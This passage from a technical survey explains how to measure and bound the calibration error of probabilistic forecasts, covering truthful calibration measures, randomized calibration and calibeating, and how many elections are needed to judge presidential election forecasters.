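If every forecast is different, K equals n and the bound is useless. Ciosek and colleagues give two methods for this situation. Both use part of the data to fit a curve g(s) that approximates the calibration function, and both rely on the inequality

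average of |s − eta(s)| ≤ average of |s − g(s)| + average of |g(s) − eta(s)|.

We can compute |s − g(s)| for every case in the rest of the data, so the first average on the right is easy to bound. If |s − g(s)| has a standard deviation of two points, 10,000 cases determine its average to within about 0.04 points with 95% confidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from |g(s) − eta(s)|, the error of the fitted curve, which we cannot bound without knowing something about eta.

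One method assumes that eta has bounded variation. The total variation of a curve is the sum of all its rises and falls. If the event never becomes less frequent as the forecast rises, eta never falls and can rise by at most 1, so its total variation is at most 1. A thousand waves like those in the impossibility proof would have a total variation of about 1,100. Ciosek and colleagues fit a curve by penalizing both its distance from the outcomes and its total variation. The fitted curve is a series of flat steps, so the data in effect determine the bins.

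The assumption that the event's probability never falls as the forecast rises is reasonable for most trained classifiers, since training should give higher forecasts to cases where the event is more likely. But no finite sample can verify it. The assumption also allows sudden jumps in the probability, so the gap between the bound and the true error shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. Halving the gap takes 16 times as much data.

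The other method makes the calibration function smooth by changing the forecasts. Before anyone sees a forecast, the system replaces it with a random number close to the original. Ciosek and colleagues use a bell-like distribution with a width of h = 1/64, which typically moves a forecast by about two percentage points. The cases with a new forecast of 70% therefore had a mixture of original forecasts around 70%, and this mixture changes only gradually as the new forecast moves to 71%. This makes the new calibration function a weighted average of the old one. Its slope can't exceed 1/(2h), or 32, and its second derivative can't exceed 3/(2h²), or 6,144, whatever the original function looked like.

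These limits still allow the true frequency to change by 32 points when the forecast changes by one point, so the method needs a lot of data. In simulations, about ten million cases brought the bound to within roughly 0.01 to 0.02 of the true calibration error.

| Method | Requirement | Gap between bound and true error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variation | A known limit on the total rises and falls of eta | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
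| Random change | The forecaster issues the randomly changed forecasts | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |

If the n^(−1/3) rate held throughout, 10,000 cases would leave a gap of 10 to 20 points, which is too large to be useful. Plaud and colleagues note that the ordinary binned estimate also has this rate, but only if eta has a limited slope. The new method guarantees this limit, and the resulting bound holds at every sample size and for any distribution of forecasts.

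The certificate applies only to the changed forecasts. Ciosek and colleagues measured how the changes affected AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher forecast than one where it didn't. They found that random changes with h = 1/64 had almost no effect on AUROC for film reviews, spam detection and image classification. They recommend using the largest h that doesn't reduce AUROC.

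AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and random changes make very confident forecasts less accurate. If the true probability is 99.9%, a forecaster who says so has an expected cross-entropy of 0.008. After the random change, the average forecast would be about 98% and the expected cross-entropy about 0.023. An engineer who needs to distinguish 99.9% from 98% would lose useful information, and would do better to check the effect on a proper score as well.

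### Confidence intervals for the calibration error

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a debiased estimate to construct an interval for the average squared calibration error. This interval requires less data but stronger assumptions. The calibration function must be smooth, and the number of bins must grow at a suitable rate with the sample size. The stated coverage, such as 95%, is exact only in the limit of large samples, though simulations supported it.

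The main difficulty is that the estimate's random error shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models. The error is proportional to 1/√n if the model is miscalibrated, but if the model is perfectly calibrated, the error is of order √B/n with B equal bins, which is much smaller in large samples. Sun and colleagues therefore construct an interval for positive values and also include zero if the estimate is low enough to be consistent with perfect calibration.

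Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing cases from the record with replacement and measuring how much the estimate varies. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially for models with a small calibration error, where people most need reliable intervals.

Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval includes zero, the model's provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. But a small sample makes this easy to achieve, just as it makes a test easy to pass. The upper end of the interval is more informative. If an interval for the top prediction runs from 0 to 0.0009, the root of the average squared error may be as high as 0.03, or three percentage points. The true calibration error can't exceed that root, so it is also at most three points.

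### Measures that are easier to estimate

Another approach is to choose a measure of miscalibration that ignores rapid waves. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible value of

average of w(s) × (y − s),

where w(s) is a weight between −1 and 1 whose slope is also between −1 and 1. If w could be any function with values in this range, the best choice would be +1 wherever forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the true calibration error. The limit on the slope prevents w from changing sign between neighbouring forecasts. For the curve with k = 10,000, the smooth calibration error is below 0.0001.

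The slope limit also makes the smooth calibration error much easier to estimate. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, notes that about 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate it with an error of ε, with no assumption about eta. Hu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate when testing for calibration, and that tests based on several other measures, including one form of binned error, need at least about 1/ε^2.5 cases. Computing the smooth calibration error means finding the best weight for every case, subject to the slope limit. Hu and colleagues point out that it is enough to enforce the limit between neighbouring forecasts, and their algorithm takes only slightly longer than sorting the data.

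The smooth calibration error is harder to interpret, though. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on 50 days and 60% on another 50, and it rains on half the days in each group. Every forecast is off by 10 points, so the true calibration error is 0.1. The weights at 40% and 60% can differ by at most 0.2, because the forecasts differ by 0.2. Weights of 0.1 and −0.1 reach that limit and give an average weighted error of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is the smooth calibration error.

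*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) relates this measure to a more intuitive one, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the example, if the forecaster cannot distinguish days within each group, the only calibrated alternative is to say 50% every day, so the distance is 0.1. But if a satellite picture showed which days would be rainy, the forecaster could raise the forecast for five rainy days from 40% to 60% and lower it for five dry days from 60% to 40%. The new forecasts would be calibrated, because it would rain on 20 of the 50 days with a 40% forecast and on 30 of the 50 with a 60% forecast. The average change would be only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

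The distance to calibration therefore depends on information that forecasts and outcomes don't contain. The lower distance to calibration avoids this by taking the smallest distance compatible with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. In the example it is 1/60, or about 0.017, reached by changing the forecast to 50% for a third of the rainy days with a 40% forecast and a third of the dry days with a 60% forecast. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof that the lower distance is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error. The distance to calibration can be much larger. If the smooth calibration error is 0.0001, the known inequalities allow any distance to calibration from 0.00005 to nearly 0.06.

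The distance is hard to compute even with the other information. Vaicenavicius and colleagues showed that every way of sorting cases into groups gives a calibrated forecaster, so computing the distance means searching all possible groupings. Ten kinds of case allow 115,975 groupings, and twenty allow more than 50 trillion. Qiao proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Estimating it from a sample also requires more data as the number of kinds of case grows.

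Qiao finds one exception. The distance computed from a sample of order 1/ε³ is unlikely to exceed the true distance by more than ε, however many kinds of case there are. A large distance in the sample is therefore good evidence that a forecaster is far from calibrated, but a small one doesn't show that the forecaster is close.

A low smooth calibration error also guarantees little for people who act on the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 50.001% on half the days and 49.999% on the other half, and it rains only on the days with the lower forecast. The smooth calibration error is about 0.000005, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice every day. Gopalan and colleagues show that such examples exist for any smooth calibration error above zero. The true calibration error here is 0.5, which would reveal the problem.

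They build on earlier work that offers a partial remedy, in which the decision-maker adds a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. With noise of up to one percentage point in either direction, the person with the umbrella makes the right choice about half the time, as they would with a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day. In general, decisions based on the noisy forecasts are provably not much worse than those based on a nearby calibrated forecaster's predictions. But the noise also hides the pattern in the original forecasts, and anyone who noticed that pattern could make the right choice every day by doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

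## How a forecaster can appear calibrated without being informative

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters gain nothing by misstating their probabilities. The usual calibration measures lack this property, because on a finite sample forecasters can often expect a lower error if they conceal what they know.

### Honest forecasts can have a higher calibration error

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers n independent events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster knows and states every probability, and another always says 50%.

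Suppose we estimate calibration error by comparing each forecast value with the observed frequency of the event at that value. The honest forecaster uses each value only once, so each observed frequency is 0 or 1 and lies at least 1/3 from the forecast. The average distance is about 0.48, however many events there are. The second forecaster gives every event the same forecast, so the expected value of the estimated error is about 0.4/√n for n events.

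Binning narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. The table gives expected errors for 10,000 events, with identical forecasts always kept in the same bin.

| Forecaster | Error without bins | Error with ten equally full bins |
|---|---|---|
| States the true probabilities | 0.48 | 0.012 |
| Always says 50% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Always says 51% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The forecaster who always says 51% is neither informative nor calibrated, but still has a lower measured calibration error than the honest one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the general reason in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. Sampling noise adds an error of order √(m/n) for a forecaster who spreads n cases across m bins, but only of order 1/√n for one who puts every case in a single bin.

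Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises the measured calibration error, whatever the outcomes. For the binned error, this follows from the triangle inequality. The original error adds up the absolute gaps in each bin, while the constant forecast has only one gap, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The result also holds for the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration.

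The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that a calibration score over a short run is improper, because it gives forecasters an incentive to ignore relevant evidence and rely on the more predictable frequency in a larger group. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 90% on 50 days and 10% on another 50. Honest forecasts have an expected calibration error of about 3.3 percentage points. Saying 50% every day reduces it to about 2.4 points, but makes the forecasts useless for deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

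Squared error would penalize this forecaster heavily, but it isn't a calibration measure, because it doesn't approach zero for every calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasters, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and is also *truthful*, meaning that its expected value on a finite sample is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

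### The averaged two-bin error

Their measure uses two bins with a movable boundary. Choose a boundary q at random between 0 and 1. Put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in the other, add up s − y in each bin, square the two sums, and divide their total by n². The averaged two-bin error is the average result over all values of q:

average over q of [(sum of s − y for s < q)² + (sum of s − y for s ≥ q)²] / n².

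Suppose the forecasts are 0.2 and 0.8 and the outcomes are 0 and 1. The differences s − y are 0.2 and −0.2. If the bin boundary q lies between the forecasts, which happens with probability 0.6, the two-bin error is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. Otherwise both cases fall in the same bin, where the differences cancel and the error is 0. The averaged two-bin error is therefore 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

To see why the measure is truthful, write p for the true probability of each event. For any one bin,

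sum of (s − y) = sum of (s − p) + sum of (p − y).

The forecaster controls the first sum on the right. The second is pure chance, with a mean of zero. If the outcomes are independent, its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in the bin. The expected square for the bin is therefore

(sum of (s − p))² + sum of p(1 − p).

Adding the two bins, averaging over q and dividing by n² gives

expected error = error against the true probabilities + (sum of p(1 − p) over all cases)/n²,

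where the first term is the same measure with p in place of y. Honest forecasts make that term zero. The forecaster can't change the second term, because every case contributes p(1 − p) whichever bin it falls in.

The ordinary squared binned error divides each bin's squared sum by the number of cases in the bin. Every occupied bin then adds about p(1 − p)/n, by the earlier formula for sampling noise, so forecasters can reduce the expected total by using fewer bins. If all the bins hold the same number of cases, the division makes no difference, and the squared error is truthful too. But keeping the bins equally full requires splitting identical forecasts between bins at random, which makes the measure awkward for forecasters who use round numbers.

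The next table applies the averaged two-bin error to two events with true probabilities of 20% and 80%.

| Outcomes | Probability | Error for forecasts of 20% and 80% | Error for 50% twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 64% | 0.012 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4% | 0.192 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 16% | 0.202 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 16% | 0.202 | 0.25 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.08** | **0.08** |

Honest forecasts do no better or worse than constant ones here, because the two mistakes in the constant forecasts cancel exactly. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are strictly better if the cases are a random sample and forecasters must choose their method beforehand. If each of the two events is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, sometimes both will have the same probability and the mistakes won't cancel. Averaged over all the combinations, the expected error is still 0.08 for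 the honest forecaster but 0.125 for the one who always says 50%.

These values are half the forecasters' expected squared errors, 0.16 and 0.25. For any calibrated forecaster and a random sample of n cases, the expected averaged two-bin error equals the expected squared error divided by n. More informative calibrated forecasters therefore have a lower expected two-bin error, but this advantage shrinks as the sample grows, while the penalty for miscalibration does not. In the example with 10,000 events, the expected values are in the right order: 0.000024 for the true probabilities, 0.000025 for always saying 50% and 0.000125 for always saying 51%. But the error for always saying 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.000035, so a single record would hardly distinguish the first two forecasters.

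Miscalibration can easily cancel within two wide bins, but moving the boundary between them and averaging the results solves this problem. Hartline and colleagues show that, with absolute values instead of squares, the result is always between two thirds of the smooth calibration error and six times that error. One can compute the measure by sorting the forecasts and going through them once in each direction, and about 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate it to within ε. Its size is harder to interpret. For the forecaster who says 40% and 60% when it rains half the time in both groups, every forecast is off by ten points, but the averaged two-bin error approaches only 0.001 in large samples.

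Measuring calibration can conflict with rewarding truthful forecasts, as in the earlier example where it rains every second day. Constant forecasts of 50% and perfect forecasts are both calibrated there. Forecasts of 25% and 75% lie halfway between the two, so a proper score should rate them better than the constant 50%, but a calibration measure must rate them worse. Hartline and colleagues explain that this conflict disappears if we only require truthfulness for independent outcomes. The derivation above also needs independence, because otherwise the variances of the outcomes in a bin don't simply add up.

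### Truthful errors for classifiers

Lu and colleagues extend the method to several classes. For class-wise calibration, they compute the squared sums separately for each class and average them. Full-vector calibration works the same way, but with vectors of differences instead of single numbers.

Top-prediction calibration is harder because the forecaster also chooses which class to name. Suppose there are ten classes, and in every case the most likely one has a true probability of 50% and another has 10%. An honest forecaster names the first class with 50% confidence and has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. A forecaster who gives every class 10%, and whose tie-breaking rule names the second class, has an expected error of 0.09/n, because rare events vary less. Lu and colleagues therefore add the share of wrong top predictions, divided by n. The totals become 0.75/n and 0.99/n, so the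 honest forecaster has the lower error. The correction is at most 1/n, so it disappears in large samples.

The measures were tested on image classifiers for CIFAR-100. Many versions of each network were saved during training, and each version was recalibrated by temperature scaling. For versions of one small network, the table shows how well the ranking by each of four calibration errors matched the ranking by classification error. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The test set had 5,000 images.

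| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction, absolute gaps | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Top prediction, squared sums without correction | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Top prediction, squared sums with correction | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Class-wise, squared sums | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Changing the number of bins can reverse a ranking based on the usual error. The correlation between rankings with 5 and 2,000 bins was −0.29 for the usual error and 0.90 for the class-wise truthful error. Across nine networks the difference was smaller, with correlations of 0.62 for the usual error and 0.91 for the class-wise truthful error.

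Lu and colleagues conclude that the reversals are artefacts of untruthful measures. The truthful errors are more stable, but their agreement with accuracy is weak evidence that they measure calibration better. For a calibrated classifier, the expected class-wise error is the squared error divided by both the number of cases, n, and the number of classes, and the correction for top predictions is the classification error divided by n. Both were therefore bound to favour accurate models. The more accurate versions may really have been slightly worse calibrated. A proper score gives much the same information more directly to someone who wants to rank nearly calibrated models.

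The theory justifies ranking two calibrated forecasters by a truthful error when one is sufficient for the other in Bröcker's sense, because the less informative one then never has a lower expected error. Lu and colleagues caution that their guarantees may fail for badly calibrated models, including language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

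Weather forecasters see each day's outcome before making the next forecast, which gives them another way to improve their apparent calibration. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on ten days and it rained on only five. If rain is certain on each of the next five days, the honest forecast is 100%, but saying 70% raises the frequency of rain on days with a 70% forecast from 50% to 67%. Hartline and colleagues call it an open question whether any sound calibration measure can be perfectly truthful for forecasts made one after another.

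Dawid studied how well calibrated a coherent Bayesian forecaster should expect to be. Such a forecaster has a single probability distribution over all future events and updates it by the rules of probability as outcomes arrive. Someone selects days for a test, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day's outcome. The rule might select all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days after a rainy one. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the test includes infinitely many days, the difference between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days approaches zero.

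On each selected day, the forecaster expects y − s to be zero on average, whatever happened before, so positive and negative differences tend to cancel. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the sum of these differences over n selected days has a standard deviation of at most √n/2, so their average shrinks to zero as n grows.

Dawid regarded this certainty as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for the maximum temperature in Denver each day, and the temperature exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. The forecaster had given such a result a chance of less than one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must consider tomorrow's temperature equally likely to fall above or below tomorrow's median, because the forecaster already used the whole record to set it. Adjusting the median for past miscalibration would mean giving two probabilities to the same event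 on the same information. Real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated, and no sensible forecaster would be certain of being so.

Seidenfeld also concluded that the prospect of long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is sure that they will be calibrated in the long run.

Actual calibration can also be a weak test of a forecaster's model. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent, with an unknown, constant chance of rain. With a uniform prior, the forecast after r rainy days out of n is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose it rains on 80% of days after a rainy day and 20% of days after a dry one. Half of all days are rainy, so the forecasts settle near 50% and are calibrated, although the model's assumption of independence is wrong. A test restricted to days after rain would expose the error, because it rains on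 80% of those days while the forecasts stay near 50%.

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none could. For any such forecaster, suppose the true chance of rain each day is a function f of the forecast s, where f(s) never equals s. For example, f could add 50 percentage points to forecasts of up to 50% and turn any higher forecast s into 1 − s. It would then rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and every other forecast would also be wrong.

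### Calibration without knowledge

The argument applies to any forecaster whose method gives a single forecast after each history. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes a simpler adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

A forecaster can defeat this adversary by randomizing, provided the weather can't depend on the day's random draw. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, for any sequence of outcomes. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives one of many later proofs.

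A forecaster can divide the scale from 0 to 100% into ten ranges and always forecast the midpoint of one of them. If some range is unused, or the observed frequency of rain on the days its midpoint was forecast lies inside it, the forecaster uses that range. Otherwise, the frequency for every range is either above or below that range. It can't be below the lowest range or above the highest, so there must be two neighbouring ranges where the frequency is too high for the lower one and too low for the upper one. The forecaster chooses between these two at random.

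For example, suppose it rained on 12 of the 20 days with a forecast of 45%, and on 12 of the 30 days with a forecast of 55%. The two forecast ranges meet at 50%. Rain on half the days would have given 10 and 15 rainy days, so the lower range has 2 too many and the upper range has 3 too few. The forecaster says 45% with probability 3/5 and 55% with probability 2/5, which favors the range with the smaller imbalance.

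| Weather | If the forecast is 45% | If the forecast is 55% | Expected change in the sum of squared imbalances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Excess rises from 2 to 2.5 | Shortfall falls from 3 to 2.5 | +0.25 |
| No rain | Excess falls from 2 to 1.5 | Shortfall rises from 3 to 3.5 | +0.25 |

The expected change is the same whether or not it rains, so an adversary can't exploit the choice. This change never exceeds 1, so after n days the expected sum of squares is at most n. With K ranges, the observed frequencies therefore lie outside their ranges by an average of at most √(K/n). For ten ranges and 10,000 days, that is 3.2 percentage points, and using the midpoint of each range as the forecast adds at most another five. Narrower ranges reduce the error from using midpoints, but more days are needed to keep the first bound as small.

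Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that when the adversary sees everything except the random draws, no method can in general reduce the error to a chosen tolerance at a rate faster than 1/√n.

The forecaster in this example has never looked at a barometer and doesn't need to know the base rate. A long record of calibrated forecasts is therefore no evidence of knowledge about the weather. Later methods also keep the forecasts calibrated on chosen subsets of days, such as those after rain, so checking calibration on those subsets doesn't test skill either.

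*Calibeating* recommends judging expertise by squared error instead. Randomizing can't produce a low squared error. If each day independently has a 50% chance of rain, nobody can expect an average squared error below 0.25. But suppose rainy spells usually last exactly two days, with a 90% chance of rain after the first rainy day and a 90% chance of dry weather after the second. A forecaster who has noticed this pattern can expect a squared error of only 0.09 on forecasts for the day after each of those rainy days. Calibration still matters to people who act on forecasts, but the forecaster also needs to know about the weather.

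### Calibeating

An expert who adopted the randomized method would gain calibration but lose all resolution. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether forecasters can become calibrated without giving up what they know. This is easy to do after all the outcomes are known, by replacing each forecast with how often the event occurred when that forecast was given. The replacement removes the calibration term from the squared error and leaves the refinement term. The difficulty is that the final frequencies are unknown while the forecasts are still being made.

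Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. They prove that in the long run the new forecasts' average squared error is no higher than the original forecaster's refinement term, for any sequence of weather and forecasts. They call this *calibeating*, because the new forecasts beat the original score by at least its calibration term.

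Not knowing the final frequency adds little to the penalty. On the k-th day with a given forecast, using the frequency so far instead of the final one adds at most 1/k to the total penalty, so m such days add at most 1 + ln(m). If ten forecast values are each used 1,000 times, the average squared error is at most 0.008 above the refinement term.

On short records, even this can exceed the benefit of replacing the forecasts. The earlier forecaster who said 80% and 20% when the frequencies were 70% and 30% had a calibration term of 0.01. If the days are independent and the two forecasts are equally common, the replacements have a higher expected squared error than the original forecasts until about day 225. After 10,000 days, the replacements' expected score is 0.2104, close to the refinement term of 0.21.

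The replacement forecasts need not be calibrated. Suppose the original forecaster always says 50%, so each replacement is the frequency of rain so far. Suppose also that an adversary makes it rain exactly when the replacement is below 50%. The replacements then stay near 50%, and their squared error approaches 0.25. This equals the original forecaster's refinement term, so they calibeat the original. But they are badly calibrated, because it always rains when they are just below 50% and never when they are 50% or more. Foster and Hart give a second, randomized method that calibeats the original forecaster and is guaranteed to be calibrated. They also extend both results to several original forecasters at once.

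*Calibeating* also covers cross-entropy, using a modified version of the simple method. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) extends calibeating to much broader classes of proper rules by reducing it to a standard problem in online learning. The refinement term is the score obtained by using the best constant forecast in hindsight for each group of days. A forecaster can therefore calibeat by running, separately in each group, a learning method whose total penalty is not much higher than that of the best constant. This works for any proper rule for which such a method exists.

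The frequency so far is unsuitable for cross-entropy because it is 0% after one dry day, and rain on the next day with the same forecast would bring an infinite penalty. Dawid's (r + 1)/(n + 2), applied within each group, avoids this because it never reaches 0 or 100%. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) covers a large family of rules that includes cross-entropy, with a total extra penalty that grows only logarithmically for all the rules at once.

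Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether the same forecasts can succeed under every bounded proper rule. If the calibration term for squared error approaches zero, so does the one for any other bounded proper rule, but calibeating under squared error does not guarantee calibeating under other rules. The dry-day and wet-day specialists from the section on proper rules show why. Both are calibrated and have the same squared error, so each matches the other's refinement term and therefore calibeats the other under squared error. But someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 10% loses more on average with the wet-day specialist, so the wet-day specialist does not calibeat the other under this person's losses.

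The remedy is to group days by both the original and the new forecast, and match the refinement term of this finer grouping. Foster and Hart call this *complete calibeating* and prove that it works for all bounded proper rules. Decision-makers who have the new forecasts can then ignore the original ones without loss in the long run, whatever their loss function. Simply replacing forecasts with past frequencies calibeats under every proper rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but it can fail under other bounded rules, such as the losses of someone who acts only when the forecast passes a fixed threshold.

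## Judging forecasters on few or dependent outcomes

The sample sizes calculated for tests and error bounds assume independent outcomes, but outcomes in elections, wars and interest rates are rarely independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each of the 50 US states on the eve of a presidential election. If the polls overstate one party's support everywhere, many of the 50 forecasts will be wrong together.

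### The effective number of outcomes

Suppose a forecaster makes n forecasts, each error y − s has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum is nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With m independent outcomes, the variance would be σ²/m. The n correlated outcomes are therefore worth

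m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 50 states and r = 0.5, this effective number is 50/25.5, or about 2.

| Correlation r | Effective number for 50 states | Effective number for 3,000 counties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of forecasts never exceeds 1/r, however many forecasts there are. Forecasting counties instead of states therefore adds little, and errors in neighbouring counties are probably more strongly correlated than errors in states.

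Ignoring the correlation between outcomes can make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose someone gives a party a 70% chance in each of 50 states, and it wins 25. If the states were independent, the observed frequency would have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a shortfall of 20 points would be strong evidence against the forecasts. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between each pair of states, the standard deviation is 33 points and the same shortfall is unremarkable.

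Correlated outcomes are a problem for assessing calibration only if the forecast errors are correlated too. Rainy days come in spells, but a forecaster who sees each day's weather before making the next forecast can take the spell into account. If the forecasts are the true probabilities given the past, their errors are uncorrelated, which is why Dawid's result on Bayesian forecasters doesn't assume that the weather on different days is independent. On election night, all the state results arrive together, so forecasters can't use one state's result to correct the forecast for another, and their errors can be correlated.

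Repeated forecasts of a single event add even less. If a forecaster says 70% on each of the 100 days before an election, all 100 errors are identical, so r = 1 and the effective number is 1. If the forecasts instead change as news arrives, each day's error is the sum of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 100%, so errors on different days share most of these changes. If the forecasts are also honest and the expected squared change is the same every day, the 100 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and updating every hour wouldn't raise that number.

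### How many presidential elections a comparison needs

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, ask how long it would take to show that a forecaster is any good. They begin by comparing a pundit who picks each winner by tossing a coin with a forecaster who picks correctly with a fixed probability. They assume that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes, which makes each election as informative as possible. The table shows how many elections the forecaster needs to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit.

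| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The website FiveThirtyEight, known for its poll-based forecasts, had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row.

Their next comparison uses probability forecasts. The favourite wins each election with a true probability of 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89%, and a rival always says the same lower number. The accurate forecaster needs 7 elections to have a 95% chance of a better average squared error than a rival who says 50%, 25 elections against one who says 70%, and 647 against one who says 85%.

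Grimmer and colleagues mistakenly report the same numbers for absolute error. Under absolute error, a forecast of 89% beats any lower forecast whenever the favourite wins more than half the time, so three elections would be enough against every rival.

To test whether state results can make up for the small number of elections, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew sequences of up to 1,000 elections from it, with realistic correlations between states. They compared the model's own forecast with four others: two published forecasts for 2020, from *The Cycle* and *The Economist*, one from the betting exchange PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's outdated forecast from 2016. The table shows how many elections passed before the true model's lead was clear at the 95% level.

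| Rival forecast | Electoral votes, absolute error | Electoral votes, squared error | Squared error on states | State winners called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cycle* | 653 | 529 | 17 | 55 |
| *The Economist* | over 1,000 | 302 | 21 | 317 |
| PredictIt | 44 | 33 | 22 | 23 |
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 39 | 29 | 14 | 27 |

These numbers show that state results help. For *The Cycle*, scoring the state probabilities cut the wait from 529 elections to 17. But 17 elections take 68 years, and the simulation assumes that politics and polling never change in that time. It also assumes that FiveThirtyEight was right, so the numbers don't rank the real forecasters.

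A better average score across states also doesn't guarantee a better forecast of the national winner. Most states are safe for one party, and a few large, close ones usually decide the election. A forecaster who does slightly better than a rival in 40 safe states but worse in the close ones could have the better average score and still give a worse forecast of the national winner.

Real records are much shorter. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based mainly on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. In 2016 and 2020, the average fundamentals forecast missed the national vote share by 0.3 percentage points, while the poll-based forecasts missed by 1.2 on average. Over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, the errors were almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.9 points. The comparison also favours the fundamentals forecasts, because it averages ten or more of them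 each year, which lets their errors cancel, but scores each poll-based forecast individually.

### What forecasters and statisticians replied

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, agrees that there are too few elections to choose between reasonable forecasts. But in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects to the claim that no one can yet tell forecasts from coin flips. Models based on fundamentals correctly predicted the winners in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, and nobody who followed those elections would have called them toss-ups. His main point is that forecasters predict vote margins, and that reducing each election to a win or a loss discards most of this information.

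Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and calls 85% of elections correctly could not be distinguished from the coin-flipping pundit until 2028. A pundit who recognized obvious landslides would be even harder to beat. They have a point if forecasts are judged only on wins and losses, since a coin would call all four of Gelman's elections correctly one time in 16.

The margin of victory can help distinguish two forecasters much better than the winner alone. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to get 59% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another expects 50%, with a standard deviation of 5. If the candidate gets 59%, the probability density at that result is about 13 times higher under the first forecast than under the second. If we knew only that the candidate won, we could favour the first forecaster by at most 2 to 1. The margin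 helps less in a close race. If the first forecaster had expected 51%, with the same standard deviations, and the candidate got 51%, the likelihood ratio would be 2.6 with the margin and 1.4 without it.

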